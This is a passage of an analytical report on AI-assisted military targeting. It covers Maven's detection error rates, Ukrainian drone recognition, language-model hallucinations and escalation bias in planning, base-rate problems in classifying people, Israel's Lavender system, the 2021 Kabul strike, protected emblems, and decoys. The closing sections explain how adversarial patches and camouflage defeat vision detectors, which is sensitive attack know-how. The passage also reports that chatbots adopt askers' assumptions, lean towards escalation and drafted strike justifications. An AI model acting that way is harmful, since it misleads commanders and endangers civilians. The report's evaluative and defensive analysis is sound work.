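These percentages may not all measure the same thing, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of its detections that are right, and the reports rarely specify which. A count of false detections per area is often more useful for the system's users. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce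 about 1,000 false detections for analysts to discard.

All these figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, and the models have changed since. The figures show that accuracy depends heavily on conditions, but not how accurate Maven is now.

### Ships and drones in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence is patchier. From 2023 the Maven team gathered a huge collection of images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. That demonstration shows that the model can succeed, but not how often. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still not where anyone would want it, and that on a boat with a single camera even a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the attempt to put such models on American drones, where automatic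 target recognition had not been successful, partly because the models arrived late and the drone makers preferred their own.

Some US planners would accept more error at sea because a weapon that misses there hits water rather than civilians, as it might in a city, Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Planners also assume that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared combat zone, so almost anything left in it would be hostile. This base-rate argument is sound only while the zone is clear of non-hostile ships. A tanker stranded there with a broken engine would look much the same to the software as it did in peacetime, but people who assumed that almost every ship was hostile would have less reason to check.

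Tracking and recognition are separate tasks for the drones in Ukraine that guide themselves once jamming cuts the link. In tracking, an operator marks an object and the software finds it again in each new frame. The software doesn't have to identify the object, so unfamiliar equipment matters less, though smoke or a tree can still break the lock. Recognition, in which the software itself identifies an object as a tank, for example, is vulnerable to every kind of shift described above.

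Video adds another difficulty because the software judges each frame separately. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a vehicle in 90% of frames would miss it in about three frames every second. Early Maven detections in Somalia flickered on and off like this, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

There are few public figures on how well Ukrainian drones recognize targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in massive offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, but it is more believable than marketing material because it runs against the company's commercial interest. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that Livingstone spoke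 to leave the final strike decision to an operator, who has to make it before the link fails if the drone is jammed.

How often the models need retraining is harder to establish, and there may be no fixed interval. Models tend to become less accurate over time, which Manson and others call "algorithmic drift", because conditions change while a finished model's weights stay the same. The change can be slow, as when summer turns to autumn, or happen overnight, as when a brigade welds new screens onto its tanks. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, US staff had companies retrain models overnight on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. A model that recognises steel ships in open water might go much longer without retraining.

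### Language models in planning and intelligence

Language models fail differently, by inventing facts, which are known as hallucinations. They build text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to how likely it is to follow what came before. They can therefore produce a false but plausible unit name or grid reference as easily as a true one, and the two read the same. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists hallucinations among the reasons why the usual measures of technical maturity do not suit AI. An analyst can check a misread image by looking at the picture, but can only spot an invented sentence in a summary of 40 reports by going back to the reports.

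The same question can also produce different answers, because most systems choose among likely fragments of text partly at random. A small change of wording can change the answer even when the randomness is off. An officer who asks three times which of two bridges the enemy will use might get the northern one twice and the southern one once. If the officer had asked only once, the system would have given a firm answer and no sign that it could easily have given the other.

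Chatbots can also take on the assumptions of the person asking, and studies that Pentagon advisers pointed out to Manson found that they can lean towards escalation, as Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). "What is this compound used for?" and "Summarise the evidence that this compound is a command post" may produce quite different reports from the same files. This matters for targeting because a request to justify a strike already assumes the conclusion, and Livingstone writes that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes in the Iran campaign.

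Some Pentagon officials have tried to counter this with standing instructions for the model to check whether its answer would lead to escalation. Manson was told that such guardrails limit the errors rather well, but thinks they need continual testing. They seem more promising for correcting a bad tone than a factual error, because a model checking its own answer has no more information than when it wrote it. Requiring a citation for each statement, and having a person or separate software open the cited document, would catch more errors.

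Public error rates for these military uses are scarce. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports mixed results from one set of trials. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster and allowed 5,000 targets a day. At that volume, if even 1% of the target files contained an invented detail, there would be 50 flawed files a day.

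Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, wants to keep uses of AI narrow enough that operators have a good intuition of what the result should look like. That works for a tool that extracts dates from intercepted messages, but it is much harder to apply to a model that any officer can ask anything.

### Whether more data, more sensors and faster updates close the gap

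Supporters of military AI reply that these problems come from immature software, and that people are a poor standard of comparison anyway. A good example comes from Afghanistan, where US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. Maven, run later on the same video, detected him in less than a second. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes a Maven team member who believes an algorithm would have prevented a friendly-fire incident in 2011, and who concludes that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

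The conclusion goes too far, since Maven did worse than soldiers in Bloomberg's own figures. It is also unclear how many other things the software marked in the shepherd video. A detector that marks everything will find a shepherd quickly, and analysts in Somalia complained that theirs picked up everything. Even so, the example points to a use where brittleness does less harm. If software looks only for people near a target that humans have already chosen, a false alarm delays the strike by some seconds, and a correct one may save a life. Crews could still mistake the absence of a warning for proof that nobody is there.

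Broader training data helps. Detection scores that had fallen to 10–30% began to recover after the models were retrained on images from Ukraine. But photographs of Russian or Chinese missile launchers are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. When the Maven team wanted to detect submarines, it found that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic images, made by computer from real ones, but these add only the angles and weather that someone thought to include.

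Adding sensors helps less than it might seem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 20% of launchers and wrongly flag 5% of other vehicles, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires both to agree, wrong flags drop to 0.25% but misses rise to 36%. If either is enough, misses drop to 4% but wrong flags rise to almost 10%. A better method of combining the sensors' scores can outperform either rule, and a radar that works through cloud is an improvement over a camera that doesn't. These figures no longer hold when the same thing causes errors in both sensors, such as wreckage that keeps the shape and metal of a working launcher. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, but for a given strike it matters more how many of them independently observed that object that day.

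Fast updates have the best record of the three, but retraining starts only after someone has noticed the failure and collected new images. That is too late for the opening days of a war, when a force may strike more targets than at any later time. A new model can also get worse at something the old one did well, so whoever approves an update for snow should also retest the model on the desert images.

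### What to check

An evaluator should ask for results by condition and ignore the overall average. Suppose 95% of the test images show clear weather and the rest show snow. A model that gets 90% of the clear images right but only 30% of the snowy ones still has an overall accuracy of 87%. A useful table has a row for each combination of terrain, weather, sensor angle and vehicle state that the force expects to meet. Each row gives the number of images, both error rates, the calibration and the score of human analysts on the same images. Empty rows mark conditions in which nobody knows how the system performs. Browne and Bailey warn that a system can pass a prototype demonstration in an operational environment and still fail on input unlike its training data.

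The system should also raise an alarm when its input is unfamiliar. The simplest version compares the date, place, sensor and viewing angle with those in the training records, and would have caught the change of angle in the Air Force test. More elaborate versions measure how far the network's internal numbers for a new picture lie from those for the training pictures, or run several separately trained models and report when they disagree. To test the alarm, an evaluator can feed in objects and scenes that the developers have never seen and count how many fail to trigger it. The alarm will still miss changes in what a familiar object means, such as a T-72 that now belongs to friendly forces, because the tank looks the same. It can also go off too often, for example on every cloudy day, which makes it as easy to ignore as a blanket warning about old data.

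Some failures will appear only in use, so a force needs a rule for switching the system off, written before anyone is under pressure to keep it on. Small Wars Journal suggests settling who may suspend the system, how staff return to manual work, and how to preserve the records for investigators. A numerical threshold makes the rule easier to apply. For example, analysts could check 50 randomly chosen detections each day from a system that should be right 80% of the time, and suspend it if 33 or fewer are correct. A system that was still 80% accurate would be suspended by chance about one day in 70, while one that had fallen to 50% would almost certainly be suspended on the first day. The analysts should also search some unflagged images for what the software missed, because the daily check covers only what it flagged.

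Suspension can be partial, so a model that fails in snow can stay in use elsewhere. Suspending a model requires people who can still do its job by hand, which takes regular practice. Without an agreed rule for suspension, operators will decide for themselves. In Somalia, operators disconnected Maven because it was useless to them at the time, and in older tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help.

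When a drone has lost its link, nobody can apply such a rule, so the limits have to be programmed into it before launch: the weather and terrain in which the crew may use self-guidance, how long the drone may continue after losing its target, and what it does then. It should break off the attack by default, because a drone that picks up a new target by itself is relying on recognition alone.

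## Telling combatants from civilians

Even recognition software that copes with snow and new camera angles only identifies what an object is. That is nearly enough to classify a tank, which is a military object whatever its crew is doing. A person's status depends on role, conduct and intent, which no camera records, and it can change within minutes. Software therefore classifies people from indirect signs.

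### What the law asks about a person

Soldiers in a regular army are lawful targets because they belong to it, and their uniforms usually show that they do. But many wars now involve armed groups whose members dress like civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to hurt protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Planting a roadside bomb meets all three conditions, but selling bread to the bomber doesn't because any harm is too indirect.

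Under the same guidance, members of an armed group are targetable at all times only if their continuing function is to fight, which excludes the group's accountants and many of its helpers. The United States defines membership more broadly. Two armies with identical evidence could therefore classify the same man differently, and better software would not resolve that difference.

Fighters regain protection from attack when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. Seen from above, someone lying on the ground may be asleep, wounded, sheltering or aiming a rifle. Raised hands may cover only a few pixels for a few seconds. A target list compiled the day before can't show whether someone has since surrendered or been wounded, so someone has to look again just before the strike.

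### Phones, movements, age and sex

Intelligence services have phone records, locations, messages, photographs and basic personal details. Developers use these as proxies, which are measurable signs that tend to go with being a fighter. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

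A proxy is useful only if it is much more common among fighters than among other people. Suppose in peacetime 60% of fighters and 5% of everyone else change phones within a few months. Changing phones then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 12. Once the bombing starts, families flee, lose phones and share them, and the figures might become 80% and 60%. Changing phones now multiplies the odds by only 1.3, but a model trained before the war would still treat it as strong evidence. This is another case of distribution shift, and it affects most of the population at once.

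A person's contacts are just as ambiguous. Viveros Álvarez warns that a system could link people to a fighter because they went to the same school or share an acquaintance. Doctors, relatives and town officials have ordinary reasons to phone fighters. She also warns that biased training data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. Sex is weak evidence even when nearly all the fighters are men. If a population of 500,000 men and 500,000 women includes 20,000 fighters, learning that someone is a man raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2% to about 4%.

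Facial recognition can identify a person, but linking that person to an armed group requires other information. Israel has reportedly used the technology at checkpoints in Gaza, according to an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

### The base rate in a whole population

Fighters are rare in most populations, so even a good classifier produces many false positives. In a population of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, a system that catches 90% of the fighters would correctly flag 18,000 people. It would also wrongly flag 49,000 people if its false positive rate were 5%, or 9,800 if the rate were 1%.

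| | 5% of others flagged | 1% of others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 49,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 65% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters the system catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

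For 90% of its flags to be right, the system could flag at most about one in 490 civilians. That would still put 2,000 civilians on the list.

Proving that a system is this good would be difficult. Testers would have to try it on nearly 1,500 people known not to be fighters, and it would have to clear every one before they could be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 490. Those people would also have to resemble the whole population, including police officers and fighters' brothers, because a sample of easy cases would make the system look much safer than it is.

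### What a second source adds

Suppose a second, independent source also identifies 90% of fighters and wrongly identifies 5% of everyone else as fighters. An army that requires both sources to agree would flag 16,200 fighters and 2,450 others, so 87% of its flags would be right instead of 27%. But it would miss 3,800 fighters instead of 2,000.

Combining intelligence sources helps less when the same thing can mislead all of them, as with a camera and a radar. Intelligence sources often depend on the same initial information. For example, an analysis of someone's calls, a record of their movements and an intercepted conversation may all depend on knowing who is carrying one phone. If a fighter gives that phone to his brother, all three will wrongly identify the brother as the fighter.

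Suppose the second source confirms 95% of the fighters flagged by the first, but also wrongly confirms 60% of the flagged civilians because both sources rely on the same phone. The list then holds 17,100 fighters and 29,400 civilians, so only 37% of the flags are right. The army has gained little, though each file looks much stronger because it cites two sources. An evaluator should trace every report to the original observation and count those observations rather than the reports.

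### Lavender as its users described it

Lavender applied this kind of classification to most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that made the system public, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated each of these residents from 1 to 100. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

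Some of the training data was unsuitable for identifying combatants. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in it. A model trained on these examples will tend to mistake a rescue worker's pattern of calls for a militant's.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the sources said, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only identity check left was whether the target was a man, which officers could often tell from the voice, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target.

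The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice would catch none of these mistakes, and civil defence workers and policemen would also pass the check.

### What the 10% error figure means

The 10% figure officers described for Lavender is the share of its flags that were wrong, which would be 3,700 out of 37,000. People often repeat it as if it were the share of civilians wrongly flagged, which would be about 100,000 people in a population of a million adults.

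The 10% error rate is itself uncertain. If the sample was 300 people, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 7% and 13%. More importantly, the army kept changing the threshold. An officer said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that broader definitions brought in civil defence workers and police. Suppose a strict setting flags 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are fighters, and a looser one adds another 10,000, of whom only 6,000 are. The error rate rises from 10% to 25%, but anyone quoting the old sample would still say 10%. The 37,000 figure was a peak, so the sample may well have come from a stricter list than the one people apply its error rate to.

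The result also depends on what the checkers counted as a correct flag. Hamas ran Gaza's ministries, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a flag on a civil defence worker as correct. The published account uses both meanings, describing the sample as a test of affiliation and the failures as people outside the military wing.

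A count of wrong flags does not measure the harm, because a strike could kill a man's whole family whether or not he had been flagged correctly. The officers said the army usually bombed these men at home, after tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, detected that they had arrived. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

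### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate targets, that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm individually for each target. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked (quoted in Elliott, 2024, *Expedient or Reckless?*).

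Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible, because the army describes how the tools and procedures were designed while the officers describe how people used them. A rating can be one layer of information on an analyst's screen and still become an approval in practice if nobody reviews it. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that senior intelligence officers and lawyers did review recommendations in a target room. Mimran adds that they sometimes rejected them.

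Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments on Elliott's article that unnamed sources deserve much more caution, that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that one could just as reasonably read the facts as an army using technology to comply with the law and reduce incidental harm. The warning about sources is fair. But the officers' central claim, that nobody had to look at the intelligence behind a junior target, does not depend on how many files lawyers reviewed.

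The share of flags that analysts rejected would do much to settle the dispute. If about 10% of the flags were wrong and analysts checked every flag, they should have rejected about one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would mean they were not catching the errors. The army could calculate this rate, and the time spent on each file, from its own records. An evaluator should ask for both figures for any system that proposes people as targets.

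The officers' accounts also leave it unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, then stopped to save munitions. Others said approval to adopt the lists came after about two weeks, and tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the 37,000 figure can't provide a basis for calculating a death toll.

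The main new source since 2024 is the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, which premiered in Venice in September 2026. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). One soldier says the goal was "quantity, not quality", Ara reports. The filmmakers say in their statement for La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) that +972 Magazine and Local Call, working with The Guardian, had already published many of the film's revelations.

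Twenty-four witnesses are better evidence than six, but they are not independent confirmation in the sense used above. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, also co-directed the film and conducted its interviews, and some of the six may be among the twenty-four. The Guardian's 2024 article, copied in the AI Incident Database, relied on the same six testimonies. The accounts are still credible because they are detailed, partly against the speakers' own interests, and in places favorable to the system. But they come through one journalist, and the army has released no records against which to check them.

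In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a legal analysis that found, on the available evidence, that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist (Guyot and Moyes, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, 2026).

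### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People working slowly and without a classifier can also mistake civilians for combatants. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children and Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians, and US forces expected another attack.

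In the 36 hours before the strike, analysts received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats, according to the briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. When one arrived at a compound linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State, analysts began to follow it, and as many as six drones were watching the area that morning. Over eight hours they saw its occupants collect a bag, pick up and drop off passengers, visit what turned out to be an aid organisation's office, and load the boot with water jugs, which the analysts took for explosives.

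Each observation seemed to support the last, but most were about as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, so they should have barely changed the odds. If the team began with odds of 1 to 20 that this was the right car and treated each of six ordinary events as doubling them, the odds would climb to 64 to 20, or about 76%, without any real evidence. The 60 reports could not correct this, because those that mentioned a white Corolla gave no way to tell which one, and the city was full of them.

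The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the handover of a computer bag seemed significant because the airport bomber had used one. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. The mistake was probably to infer that the intelligence referred to that house and that car. Here, people made the fusion error from the imagined strike at the start of the kill chain.

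On the public evidence, the strike was a human error, though some accounts connect it with AI. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, suggests that software may have matched the loading of the car to a car-bomb pattern, but it acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said his forces selected the car because of its movement at a location they were already watching. The inspector general's full review is classified, but its reported findings name no AI system. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes only 66 redacted pages of Central Command's separate investigation.

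The strike weakens two common assumptions about targeting. The first is that more time would prevent such errors. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, though he also said there was no time to establish the driver's normal routine, the observation most likely to have helped. The second is that human judgment is a safe standard for measuring machines. An Israeli officer disputed this in defending Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about consistency is reasonable, but a system trained on badly labelled data will make its errors just as consistently.

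### Protected emblems

Some civilians and medical staff carry signs so that they are not mistaken for combatants. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and aid organisations add their own logos. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military models mostly learn to detect threats, and that these markings appear to be missing from their training data or treated as background. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers.

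Without its markings, aid work can look military. Relief staff travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and contact armed groups to arrange safe passage. A classifier trained on military movements might give a food convoy a high score for these reasons. Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in April 2024, though the article does not show that software selected it.

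A proposal in Just Security includes a pass/fail test in which a system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. This test is one of the more practical ideas in the field because an emblem, unlike intent, is visible and has a fixed design. Before deployment, regional commanders would also certify that a system accounts for local aid organisations and civilian conditions, and the ICRC would convene a group to set standards for training data.

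A system that never recommends anything would pass this test, so testers should also show the same vehicles with and without emblems and compare the results. The images should include dirt, shadow, damage and steep angles. A cross one metre wide covers only about two pixels by two in a satellite image with a resolution of 50 centimetres, and paint may not show on a thermal camera at night. Failure to find an emblem must therefore never count as evidence that a target is military.

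Enemies may also misuse emblems. Just Security acknowledges this but says the duty to protect civilians remains. An army could set its system to withhold the automatic recommendation when it detects an emblem and send the case to a person, who can look for evidence of misuse. This would delay an attack on a fraudulent ambulance but would not rule it out. Recognizing emblems will not help if commanders choose to attack anyway. ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) observes that hospitals come under attack every day despite having some of the strongest protections in the law of war.

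### Using AI to find civilians

AI is more likely to protect civilians if it looks for people without trying to decide who is a fighter. Detecting a human figure in a courtyard is an ordinary recognition task. Detecting a child is harder, but it still depends on appearance rather than intent.

Such a tool might have helped in Kabul. The inspector general said careful study of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. The strike team had reported only two adult men. Software that checked every frame might have drawn attention to the child, as Maven later did with the shepherd in the Afghan video. It might also have missed the child, because the figures were, by McKenzie's account, partly obscured and only briefly visible. No one has published a test of a detector on that footage.

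The Israeli military's defenders say AI also helps it limit harm to civilians. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents an interview on how the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. Estimating how many people are in a building before a strike is sensible, but the result depends on how accurate the estimate is and what commanders do with it. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. Even an accurate estimate of 15 civilians would not prevent a strike if 20 civilian deaths were permitted.

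Ben Daniel argues that more precise weapons and targeting encourage armies to strike more often, so greater accuracy does not ensure restraint. If a tool halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army strikes four times as often, twice as many civilians die. Israel said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the government wanted a much larger campaign, but it shows why a lower error rate per strike doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths overall.

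Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) object in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* to asking whether AI outperforms error-prone humans, because people and software produce the outcome together. A comparison is still possible, but it has to be between whole teams that use the tool and whole teams that don't.

No published study measures how a detector affects whether strike crews notice civilians. An army could test this by replaying recorded strikes, including some that killed civilians unexpectedly, to crews who do not know the outcome, and giving the detector to only half of them. The useful results would be how many civilians each group noticed in time to stop the strike, how often each group stopped a strike for no reason, and whether crews with the detector missed more of the people it failed to mark.

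## Decoys, disguises and false signals

Snow, an old database entry or a borrowed phone can mislead a targeting system by accident, but an enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Spoofing feeds false signals to a sensor or system so that it misjudges what is there. An adversarial input is an object, image or text designed to make a model err. Decoys and camouflage are much older than either, and they can fool software as well as people.

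| Method | What it exploits | What the opponent must know | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Resemblance to a real target in a picture, radar echo or radio signal | Which sensors are looking, and how a real target appears to them | Wasted weapon |
| Camouflage | Reliance on outline, contrast or heat | Which sensors are looking | Missed target |
| Adversarial pattern | The visual patterns one network has learned | The network or a close imitation, and the likely distance and angle | Missed target or wrong label |
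| False navigation signal | Trust in satellite signals | The signal format and roughly where the receiver is | Missed target or attack on the wrong thing |
| False identification signal | Trust in what a ship, aircraft or radio reports about itself | The message format, and any secret codes | Attack on the wrong thing or missed target |

An attacker who hits a dummy launcher wastes the missile and, if the dummy stood beside a house, may also kill the people inside. The law of war permits decoys and camouflage as ruses, but it forbids pretending to be a civilian or a medic in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

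### Eight Marines and a person detector

An opponent may need to know very little about a detection system to fool it, as a DARPA trial showed. The agency's Squad X programme was developing software to detect people approaching a squad, and Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot carrying the system and touch it undetected. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

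The training data showed people walking, so the network had learned what walking people look like. The Marines exploited that without access to the software, and an enemy could have guessed the same weakness. A human sentry would presumably have been suspicious of a box moving across open ground.

The trial is weaker evidence about detectors in general. With no detections in eight attempts, the true detection rate against such tricks could be as high as about 31%, and the Marines who worked in pairs did not make independent attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. Developers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, but the Marines thought of these tricks in a day and could have thought of more, so a test with cooperative subjects can't predict how a system will perform against people trying to beat it.

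### Decoys that use up weapons

Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the largest current use of decoys. Alongside armed Shahed drones, Russia launches cheap foam and wooden decoys, called Gerbera and Parodiya, whose radar echoes resemble a Shahed's. Defenders can therefore mistake a decoy for an armed drone even when their radar works properly.

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches in 2025, of which about 22,300 (41%) were decoys. The decoy share for January to August is an estimate, because Ukraine only began publishing approximate numbers of armed drones in September. A Ukrainian air force spokesman gave a similar figure of 40% in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the share at 35–40% in large attacks.

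Much of the decoys' appeal is that they cost far less than the missiles used to shoot them down. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of the decoys at under $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which gives the defender the cost advantage if enough of them are in the right place.

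Software that recognised decoys would save interceptors but let some armed drones through. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, 300 of them armed. If a classifier recognised 90% of the 353 decoys and mistook 5% of the armed drones for decoys, the defenders would save about 318 shots and leave 15 armed drones unopposed. Some decoys also carry small munitions or film the defences, so ignoring a correctly identified one is not always safe.

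Hit rates do not show how well the decoys work. That night 20% of the armed drones hit something, compared with 70–80% in some smaller attacks. But Anokhin writes that the large attacks serve mainly to exhaust air defences so that more missiles get through, and drone hit rates do not count those missiles.

Decoys are also spreading elsewhere. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in Russian trenches. The American ADM-160 MALD decoy makes enemy radar track aircraft that don't exist, according to *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026). *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

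There is much less evidence on how well any of this fools AI. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, once faked a radio call for help from a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed enemy soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. The call fooled people, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He had a commercial reason to claim more, because he founded a company that develops decoys.

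### Camouflage and adversarial patterns

Ordinary camouflage already makes recognition software much less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for locating objects and naming them correctly, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered the score most.

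The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two types can matter as much as missing a vehicle. If one side drives Leopard 2 tanks and the other T-90s, mistaking one for the other could lead to an attack on friendly forces.

An adversarial pattern is designed to cause errors in a particular neural network. Training reduces a network's errors by adjusting its weights, and an attacker reverses this process by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image until the errors grow. The result is often a patch of coloured blotches that means nothing to a person. The attacker needs either the network itself or an imitation close enough that the same pattern works on both.

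In a 2022 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target network. The study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, used a simple network that classified tiny pictures with 73% accuracy. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. But both could alter every pixel of the digital image, which in war would require breaking into the system first.

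### From the laboratory to the field

An attacker without such access has to put the pattern on a real object, where it must still work when printed, seen from a distance and in changing light. The RAND team attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. The patches reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the field they stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

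A pattern that must be one metre wide to work against a camera 60 metres away would need to be 100 metres wide to work against the same camera at six kilometres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker might need patches the size of a football field, which would suit only targets that seldom move. They add that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still reveal a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, but a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

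Newer results are less reassuring at short range. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around it. The attacker again had full knowledge of the detector.

| Patch position | Fall in detector's confidence, digital test | Field, from about 40 m | Field, from about 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
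| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| Around the car | 86% | 25–57% | none reported |

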